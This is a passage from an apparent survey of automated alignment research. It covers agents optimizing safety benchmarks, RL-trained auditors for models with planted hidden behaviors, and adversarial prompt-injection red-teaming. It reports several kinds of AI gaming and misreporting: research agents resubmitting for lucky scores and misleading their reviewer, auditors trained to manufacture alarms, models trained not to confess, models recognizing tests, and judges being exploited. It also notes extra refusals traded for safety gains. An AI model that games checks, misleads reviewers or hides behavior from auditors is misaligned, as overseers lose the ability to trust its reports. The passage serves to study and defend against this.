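If a model's rate of honest answers rises from 40 to 70 percent, it has gained 30 of the 60 points available, or half the headroom. The formula has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling.

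Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. These three invented methods have the same ordinary average:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even improvement | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uneven improvement | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 36% |
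| One benchmark unchanged | 90% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

An agent therefore can't get a good score by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. This strictness would be a problem in RL, though, because a method that fixes two benchmarks out of three gets the same zero as one that fixes none, and a group of zeros gives GRPO no training signal.

The best methods closed between about a quarter and nearly all of the headroom:

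| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
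| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages come from a chart in the study's first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised paper's text gives matching numbers for deception and sycophancy.

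The winning method for deception is an example of such a fix. The agent built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true. For instance, one prompt might give the capital of Australia as Canberra and the other as Sydney. Using answers it had given when nobody was pressing it, the model learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one. Without the true examples, it might have learned to contradict people whether or not they were right.

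Chen and colleagues picked models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve, which made success more likely. Each score was also cheap. Half an hour of training costs $1 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about $7 for a reward in the nanoGPT speedrun. Neither figure includes the cost of running the agents.

### What the capability check let through

Because a model can become safer by becoming useless, every method also had to pass tests of general knowledge (300 questions), grade-school mathematics (200) and following precise instructions (200). A method failed if, on any test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's.

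These intervals are wide because there are so few questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check detects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Knowledge scores mostly held up.

Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no real effect on instruction-following, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten tails in a row, or 1 in 1,024. Several of the ten results share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. The methods still seem likely to weaken instruction-following.

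The wording changed accordingly between versions. The first release's abstract described the methods as preserving general capability, and Anthropic's August 28, 2026 announcement under the same title said they worked "without degrading capabilities." The revised abstract uses "largely preserving," and the revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The first release said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The revision refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance, which is more accurate because people still choose the benchmarks and decide how large a side effect to accept.

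### Held-out tests and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid from the agents one benchmark that covered the same kind of misbehavior in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, used an agent working with software tools. The highest-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted.

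They then used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for the kind of automated audit that Leike described. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and rated the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri was the less biased test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

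For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard:

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved almost all of the safety gain. On deception, the top method was no safer than the middle one, and the method near the bottom was worse than no training despite a slightly positive benchmark score. Higher benchmark scores may stop reflecting greater safety beyond a certain point, or such small models may have little room left to improve. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right, or even to establish that the gains level off. But if they do, an agent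 trained on this score would keep earning higher rewards for changes that no longer make the model safer.

The researchers showed that several benchmarks were needed by giving teams only one each. One team worked on a prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9 percent of its headroom, but the same method closed 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and did worse than the original model on a third. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference to the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

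Good environments cost more than the $1 reward suggests, because somebody has to find several benchmarks that measure the same failure in different ways and make sure they work. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written about at least one of the failures. Participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The researchers then implemented and scored these ideas. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

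The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. This difference matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem with a small change.

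The agents' early attempts weren't always better than the human ideas. In the first release, the team of agents took 14.5 hours to overtake the best of the seven human ideas on jailbreaks. Much of the agents' advantage seems to come from being able to try again, which was cheap because using the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people. Chen and colleagues, who don't treat this as a direct contest, suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

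Thirty new runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. One possible reason is that the later agents began with a thorough literature survey, which already gave them plenty of directions to choose from. In a test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their work more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

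### Cheating under supervision

After each run, a monitoring model searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, after a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well, and none won.

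The 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, from agents that weren't trying very hard to hide it. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more focused on reward could tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs. RL could produce such a researcher by reinforcing the tricks that increased its reward.

### Optimizing the audit itself

Petri was an independent test in most of the August study, but in three further experiments the agents optimized the Petri score directly, which made it the proxy.

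Two of these experiments used larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For each model, twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, worked for a week on ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, including some new ones such as encouraging emotional reliance. Chen and colleagues scored each method by taking the geometric mean over the behaviors that improved and multiplying it by the share that improved, because an ordinary geometric mean would have given zero to any method that left one of the ten unchanged. A method that closes 25 percent of the headroom on eight behaviors and does nothing for the other two scores 0.8 × 25 = 20.

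Both models became safer on all ten behaviors, and fixing one behavior rarely made another much worse. The main tradeoff was with helpfulness. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this problem. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

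The rejected model averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10 (refusing something plainly harmless), so it wasn't refusing everything. The original model averaged 1.01. Many people might accept that much extra caution for twice the safety gain. The limit is a judgment about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and the agents' whole search depended on it.

These scores cost far more than those on small models. Twelve agents with eight GPUs each used about 16,000 GPU-hours in a week. GLM-4-32B's agents submitted 341 versions in that time, so each score took about 47 GPU-hours, or $95 at $2 per GPU-hour.

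The third experiment came closest to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by one index. This early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

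Sonnet 5 was aiming at this particular audit, whereas Anthropic's full alignment training had to produce a model that behaves well in many situations the audit doesn't cover. The 2,400 examples are therefore not a near-replacement for that training, despite those numbers. Chen and colleagues caution that the result applies only to the ten failures, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further RL on other tasks. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can quickly raise an alignment score on a production-grade model, which the April study had failed to do.

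Petri has a further weakness as a target, because a model may notice the test and behave well only there. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the test harder to notice. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (March 2026) reported that Petri conversations were still easy to tell from real use. In audits for reward hacking, the conversations averaged only 4.6 percent on a measure of realism. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average to 32.8 percent, and the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. That is somewhat reassuring for those audits, but the models hadn't been trained to do well on them. In the August experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected versions that showed more signs of recognizing a test, but this can't catch a model that recognizes the test without showing it.

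### The same loop with a different target

Apart from the target, these agents do much the same work as those in PostTrainBench:

| | PostTrainBench | Main study of ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model to improve | Base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | Chat model with 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Target | One capability benchmark | Three to five safety benchmarks |
| Computing budget | 10 hours on one GPU for the whole attempt | About 30 minutes on one GPU per method |
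| Forbidden shortcuts | Training on test questions, submitting another model | Training on test questions, copying a stronger model |
| Check for side effects | None in the score | Three capability tests |

The similarity supports Cotton-Barratt's view that experimental alignment research needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research. Tools made for one kind of research should also help with the other. Gao and colleagues list several recent systems that do better on PostTrainBench because they organize the agent's data experiments or give it clearer tools for planning and evaluation, and none of these improvements depends on the benchmark measuring capabilities.

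Wen and colleagues point out that the logs of their alignment agents' work, including failures, could help train future agents. Gao and colleagues have already done this with sessions on mostly capability benchmarks, and the same method should work for alignment sessions.

In practice, alignment environments differ from capabilities environments most in their side effects. A model can score better on many safety tests by refusing to answer, which would not improve its score in mathematics. An alignment environment therefore also has to measure whether the model is still useful, and each added measurement is another proxy that an agent might exploit.

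### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues' agents started with failures that people had already identified and turned into benchmarks. If a new model fails in a way nobody has thought of, agents have no score to improve. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier failures to predict which new ones will appear in the next generation of models. They also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test.

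Some known failures are too rare to measure with a small number of test conversations. Suppose a fix halves how often a model misbehaves. If the rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, about 55 test conversations with each version are enough to detect the change four times out of five. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, detecting the change as reliably takes about 47,000 conversations with each version. A rare failure can still be serious for a model that has millions of conversations a day.

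Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. In the August study, five agents could try about 150 methods in 48 hours because each method took half an hour to train and the tests were short. If every test took two days, they could complete only five tests in the same 48 hours.

Bowkis and colleagues call other alignment problems hard to supervise, such as estimating whether a developer's next model is scheming. Better scores on deception or sycophancy would help with that estimate, but no formula converts those scores into a probability of scheming.

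Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on alignment is harder to get. Their study didn't compare the two, and its scores cost $1 each, less than many in capabilities research. Long tasks are slow to test in both fields. The worry is more convincing for rare failures. Developers who train a model on week-long projects learn something from nearly every attempt because they can see how much the model got done. Alignment researchers looking for a rare kind of sabotage in the same attempts may go through a thousand before they find one example to learn from.

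## Training models to audit other models for hidden misbehavior

In the experiments on alignment scores, researchers told the agents which failure to fix, but an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model. A grader usually can't tell what the auditor missed, so researchers can plant a problem in the model themselves and know what a good auditor should find.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used planted problems to train Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as an auditor. Because the experiment updated the auditor's weights, it is the most direct test so far of whether an alignment research task can become an RL environment. The training worked only after two reward designs had failed.

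### An answer key made in advance

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether human auditors could find misbehavior planted in a model. The researchers chose the objective that they trained the model to pursue, so they had clear criteria for judging the auditors' answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. But this kind of test needs skilled people who don't know the answer, and each person can take it only once. RL requires thousands of attempts, so an AI has to replace the human auditors.

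Researchers commonly plant a behavior in one of two ways. They can describe it in the target's system prompt, the instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts and that the auditor can't see. Each new target then takes only a paragraph of text. They can also fine-tune the target until it behaves that way without instructions, which takes a training run for each target. Rosu and Wang trained their auditor on prompted targets, then also tested it on fine-tuned ones. The auditor talks to a target over many turns, tries different situations, and reports what seems wrong.

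### Where existing auditors failed

The fine-tuned targets came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviors. These include agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to show each behavior, using either sample conversations or invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to admit to the behavior, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 targets. The models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts before this second step, and on about 2 percent after the stronger version of it.

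The investigator was Haiku 4.5 without any special training. It questioned a target and then submitted ten guesses, and the benchmark counted a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, including these:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Behavior found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
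| A version of the target with its internal activity pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Text for the target to continue, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0% |

The hardest targets had learned their behavior from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator succeeded on these targets an average of 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

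Rosu and Wang slightly overstate this benchmark's result when they cite it as showing that production auditing systems largely fail against hardened targets. The investigator was not Anthropic's production auditor, and Petri ran with its default scenarios, which are mostly about opportunities for sabotage and don't match the planted behaviors well.

Some failures seem to come from a lack of practice. In two thirds of the runs where investigators could have the target continue raw text, they never tried it. Another target became increasingly peppy over a conversation. The Petri summaries described this, but the investigators wrongly concluded that it was sycophancy. If the problem is knowing how to use the tools and evidence, RL is a plausible remedy.

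AuditBench would make a poor training environment, though. An auditor that had memorized the 14 behaviors could submit ten of them every time and succeed in 10 of 14 cases, or 71 percent, without asking any questions. That would beat every tool in the table. The benchmark doesn't penalize the nine or more wrong guesses in each submission. It is more useful as a held-out test for an auditor that has practiced on other targets.

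### Two rewards that training exploited

Rosu and Wang first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation on its own. The first, a concerningness score derived from Petri, was higher when an investigation turned up something more alarming. It was used on ordinary production models with nothing planted in them. The second was a binary reward, used on targets with a planted behavior.

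Training exploited both. Auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to narrate conclusions that they hadn't established.

An example with invented scores shows why the first reward leads to false alarms. Four rollouts investigate the same harmless model, and a grader rates each result from 1 to 10 by how concerning it is. The last column is each rollout's GRPO advantage.

| Investigation of a harmless model | Score | Advantage |
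|---|---|---|
| Asks realistic questions and finds nothing | 1 | −1.15 |
| Asks realistic questions and finds some flattery | 2 | −0.82 |
| Has the model play a villain and reports its threats | 7 | +0.82 |
| Badgers the model until it "confesses" to sabotage | 8 | +1.15 |

The update makes the two honest investigations less likely and the two misleading ones more likely. After enough updates, the auditor will raise an alarm about any model it audits. The grader judged the transcripts correctly, since the last two are more alarming, but those two show what the auditor did to the model and very little about how the model behaves otherwise. Human auditors face the same problem. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, lists as an open question how to tell lasting misbehavior from cases where a tester has tricked a model.

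Planting a behavior in the target model lets the grader check the auditor's answer, but a binary reward scores a careful investigation the same as a confident guess that happens to be right. And if every target has something wrong with it, reporting a problem never lowers the auditor's reward.

Rosu and Wang had a language model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 test transcripts and then grouped the summaries. The auditor trained on the binary reward had become aggressive and manipulative. The one trained on concerningness pressured its targets into confessing, and some of its investigations failed outright.

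### Comparing investigations and clearing innocent models

The reward that worked was pairwise, with a judge model reading two investigations of the same planted target in the same scenario and deciding which is better. This removes some of the luck, because the target is equally easy to expose in both. The judge also doesn't need a fixed scale for scoring audits. It can favor an auditor that ran a careful comparison over one that only asserted a conclusion.

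Pairwise rewards also produce a training signal more reliably. Each rollout's reward can be its share of wins against the others in its group. If a judge can put four investigations in a clear order, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, even if all four are mediocre and would have received the same pointwise score. The drawback is that comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, while scoring each rollout separately takes eight.

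However, when audits are scored by comparison, the best of four gets a full reward even if all four are bad. Also, "nothing is wrong" is never the right answer for a target with a planted behavior. Rosu and Wang therefore mixed in benign targets, which have no planted behavior, and found that they needed them to keep false positives low. In the best version, benign targets made up half of each training batch.

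The effect is easy to see with a simplified reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an auditor finds clear evidence on 60 percent of planted targets and never on benign ones. When it has no clear evidence and the target is a planted one, its best guess is right 20 percent of the time. These are the average rewards for each verdict when the evidence is unclear:

| Training targets | Accuse anyway | Report no problem |
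|---|---|---|
| All planted | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half planted, half benign | 0.06 | 0.71 |

If every training target has a planted flaw, the auditor always does better by accusing. When half the targets are benign, about 71 percent of the unclear cases are benign, so the auditor does much better by reporting no problem in those cases. The developer's choice of mixture therefore determines how suspicious the auditor becomes. An even split is convenient for training, but nobody knows what share of real models have a serious hidden flaw. An auditor trained on too many benign targets could learn to give up early when a flaw is hard to find.

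### What the trained auditor could do

After three passes through the training tasks, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Haiku also scored 99.6 on avoiding false positives. Its realism score, which measures how much an audit resembles ordinary use, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus. Rosu and Wang describe the two models as matched on a composite of these measures. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, so the result is better evidence of how much training can improve a small model than of how good the best auditors are.

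The auditor's methods also improved. It came to rely on controlled experiments rather than pushing for a confession. It changed the framing or the situation and compared the target's answers, which is close to what a human researcher would do, though nobody had written this out as a rule. Auditors trained against several families of target models used a wider variety of strategies.

Most importantly, Rosu and Wang report that the trained auditor also did well on AuditBench's fine-tuned targets, using a different set of tools. When a system prompt sets the hidden behavior, an auditor can find it by getting the target to leak its instructions. AuditBench's system prompts give the model a fictional name but don't mention the hidden behavior, so leaking them wouldn't have revealed it. At least part of what the auditor learned must therefore be more general than extracting prompts.

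The auditor became more realistic without a separate reward for it, but a score of 14 leaves a lot of room for improvement. Kissane and colleagues measured realism in a different setup by showing a judge an audit next to a real conversation and counting how often it mistook the audit for the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50 percent of the time. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the rate was close to zero even when the auditor had real system prompts and tools. A more detailed scenario raised the rate to 15 percent, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it to 19.3 percent.

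The scenario itself revealed the audit. The judge even treated real conversations as suspicious when they involved harmful requests. A developer who added a reward for realism might therefore get an auditor that avoids high-stakes situations, because mild ones look more natural.

### The judge as a new weak point

Models can learn to exploit a pairwise judge too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general requests with a pairwise judge. The model learned to insert false signs that the text had ended, to make up requirements that its own answer happened to meet, and to praise itself. These tricks also worked on a judge it hadn't trained with. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the baseline's about 91 percent of the time, nearly as often as it preferred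 those of OpenAI's o3. Training with pairwise comparisons took roughly six times as long as training with pointwise scores.

Unlike a judge of creative writing, a judge of audits has an answer key if it knows the planted behavior. Checking the conclusion against that behavior should rule out the crudest tricks, but it helps less in deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion or which of two correct audits is better. Strong models make mistakes on such questions. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes credited an attack with breaking a policy that it hadn't broken.

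AuditBench also uses a language model as a grader, but this grader only decides whether a guess matches a known description, which makes it harder to sway with persuasive writing. Transfer to AuditBench is therefore more convincing than a rising score from a judge similar to the one used in training. A developer could also have people periodically read a sample of the winning investigations and change the judge if it is rewarding the wrong things.

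### How realistic planted behaviors are

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. An auditor trained on model organisms might find other planted flaws, but it is much less certain to find misbehavior that arose by accident.

*Three types of model organism* classes AuditBench's targets as worst-case organisms. The hope is that their bad behavior is harder to deal with than any real model's, so a method that works on them should also work in practice. Their makers trained them hard not to confess, which makes them worst cases in one respect, but they may be unusually easy to audit in another. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 organisms and found that training on one narrow behavior leaves marks in a model's internal activity that reveal the behavior.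 *The model organism lottery* warns that such quirks could be unrealistically easy to interpret. A flaw that developed gradually over a long training run, alongside everything else the model learned, might leave no such marks.

The worry about internal traces applies mostly to tools that look inside a model, since an auditor that only talks to its target can't see them. But how a behavior was planted also affects whether an auditor can find it through conversation. Averaged over all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of target and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors. Results that vary this much with the planting method can't be used to predict how an auditor would do on a flaw that nobody planted.

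Planted behaviors can still show that an auditor catches the obvious cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an auditing agent examine five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the test supports only the title's claim about overt saboteurs.

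Like the alignment benchmarks, planted behaviors cover only problems that people have already thought of. Auditors may learn general habits of investigation that also work on unfamiliar problems. Developers could get some evidence of this by leaving whole categories of misbehavior, such as deception, out of training and then testing the auditor on them.

Accidents in training occasionally provide more natural examples of flaws with known causes. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. A tool for reading the model's internal activity suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Cases like this would make excellent test problems for auditors because the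 flaw was unplanned and researchers could confirm its cause, but there are far too few of them to train on.

### Rewards that need no planted behavior

The tool in that investigation was itself trained with RL. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to translate a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading, into plain English. Nobody has an answer key for this, so they built a reward from a round trip:

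1. One model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. The first model's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction comes.

The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. GRPO compares several descriptions of the same activation. Before RL, the two models had learned from text summaries and explained roughly 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. RL raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. An auditing agent with this tool was better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents with the other tools tested.

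This reward is automatic and needs neither a planted flaw nor a judge, but it is still a proxy. During training, the descriptions became more informative, but they still contained false claims about the text at about the same rate, and the writing got worse. For example, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentioned. Such a claim can survive training because it still gives the second model a roughly correct hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting the themes of the descriptions more than the details.

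Experiments on a model's own behavior can also provide an answer key. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one detail in a prompt and checking whether the model's decision changes. The model then earns a reward for mentioning that detail in its explanation if the decision changed, or for leaving it out if the decision stayed the same. A program can run many such tests without anyone having to know in advance what influences the model.

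The largest example comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one model to plant malicious instructions in web pages, emails and files that other models read. The attacker earns a reward for achieving an assigned goal, such as getting the other model to reveal simulated private data. It gets nothing if it breaks the rules, for instance by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defending models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't do well just by refusing to work.

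OpenAI used about as much compute on this as on the RL training of its recent GPT-5 models. The trained attacker found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in a test on unfamiliar scenarios. On easy problems it did about as well as GPT-5.5, the model it started from, but it kept making progress on hard ones where GPT-5.5 got stuck. Attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, and training against a varied group of defenders reduced this. Rosu and Wang likewise saw more varied strategies when their auditor trained on several model families.

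Most of the environments were converted capabilities environments. Wallace and colleagues took tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in web browsing, office software and coding, and let the attacker change one part of what the defender would read. For this type of safety work, a company that builds more capabilities environments also gets more safety environments with little extra work. The method works because a red-teamer has a specific behavior to elicit from the other model, and a program can often check whether that behavior occurred. An auditor has no such target, so its developers still have to supply the answer.

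## Rewards for research that has no automatic score

Rosu and Wang could train their auditor because somebody had planted the answers, which isn't possible for judgments such as whether a research question deserves a year of work or whether a safety argument for a model is sound. Developers can still try to produce rewards for such tasks. They can have a model grade the work against a checklist, train models to predict the results of finished experiments, or train on checkable tasks and rely on the skills to transfer. They can also use scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI work that humans can't reliably judge unaided, usually by dividing a hard judgment into easier ones.

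### Checklists taken from published papers

A published paper shows, after the fact, what a good plan for the research should have included. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this to train a model to write research plans:

1. A language model reads a paper and describes the problem that the researchers faced before they had their main idea.
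2. It also lists 15 features that a valid plan must have. Another model keeps the best ten, which form the rubric.
3. The model in training sees only the problem and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
4. A grader, which is a copy of the same model from before training, sees the rubric as well and decides which items the plan satisfies.

The reward is the share of items the plan satisfies, minus 1 if the plan exceeds the length limit. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items gets 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Without a limit, the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to cover more items.

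One problem is to design a system that rewrites the instructions for software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some rubric items repeat requirements from the problem, while others cover things it doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting. The grader counts an item as met only if the plan addresses it and that part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, which include not being vague and having no obvious flaws. The grader is no more capable than the original model, but its task is easier because it has the rubric.

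Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 6,872 problems from machine learning papers. Then 25 experts compared its plans with the untrained model's on 100 new problems, with three experts per problem and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time, and its average rating was 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. They also considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. The improvement was uneven, though:

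| Which plan is better in this respect? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Avoids unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

The plans became more thorough but also more complicated, probably because the grader often missed wasted effort. Its efficiency scores for the plans rose during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A company training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to use for this check and would need human experts instead.

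Even frontier models were noisy judges. A jury of three scored 0.297 for agreement with the experts' majority, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For RL, the main danger is any error that the judges make consistently.

RL clearly outperformed imitation in tests with a smaller model. Training on solutions summarized from the papers lowered the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0 to 3.4 percent, while RL raised it to 29.7 percent. The summaries themselves satisfied only 24.1 percent because they left out important details.

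Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which would lead to better results. The model also didn't learn to choose research questions, because it was always given one. A rubric taken from a single paper can favor that paper's solution. In the example about tool instructions, one item requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, although a plan could be good without it.

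This method should work about as well for alignment as for capabilities, since rubrics can be drawn from papers in either field. The skill also seems fairly general, as a version of the model trained only on medical papers improved by 15 percent on machine learning problems. But rubrics repeat the mistakes of the papers they come from. For example, a rubric based on a physics paper from 1880 might have required every plan to account for the luminiferous aether, which does not exist. In capabilities research, poor results would usually reveal such a mistake, but a safety test based on a mistaken assumption may give a falsely reassuring result.

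Some methods avoid rubrics by changing the task. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns such requests into a game in which one player is secretly a spy. Players earn more if fewer others suspect them, and they also earn a reward for identifying the spy. Because the environment picks the spy, it can score the players without a judge. Both papers are about tasks such as creative writing, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent game would be for a research question.

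### Predicting the results of finished experiments

Choosing what to research partly means guessing which ideas will work. Testing these guesses against finished experiments takes little time or compute because the results already exist.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a chatbot. Their system reads descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding older papers. On 1,585 pairs that each included an idea too new for GPT-4.1 to have read about, the system was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent without fine-tuning.

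The comparison with human experts was much smaller, with 45 pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, while a majority vote of five experts got 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic gives 27, two fewer than the system. In a test on unpublished ideas, the system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours trying out each of those ideas, so even a modest ability to predict the results could save a lot of work.

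That system learned directly from the correct answers, without RL. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) turned the same kind of prediction into an RL environment with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. An 8-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It gets 3 points for a correct pick and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 point for the format. The table shows the percentage of pairs it got right. A pair counts as right only if the model picks the correct winner in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

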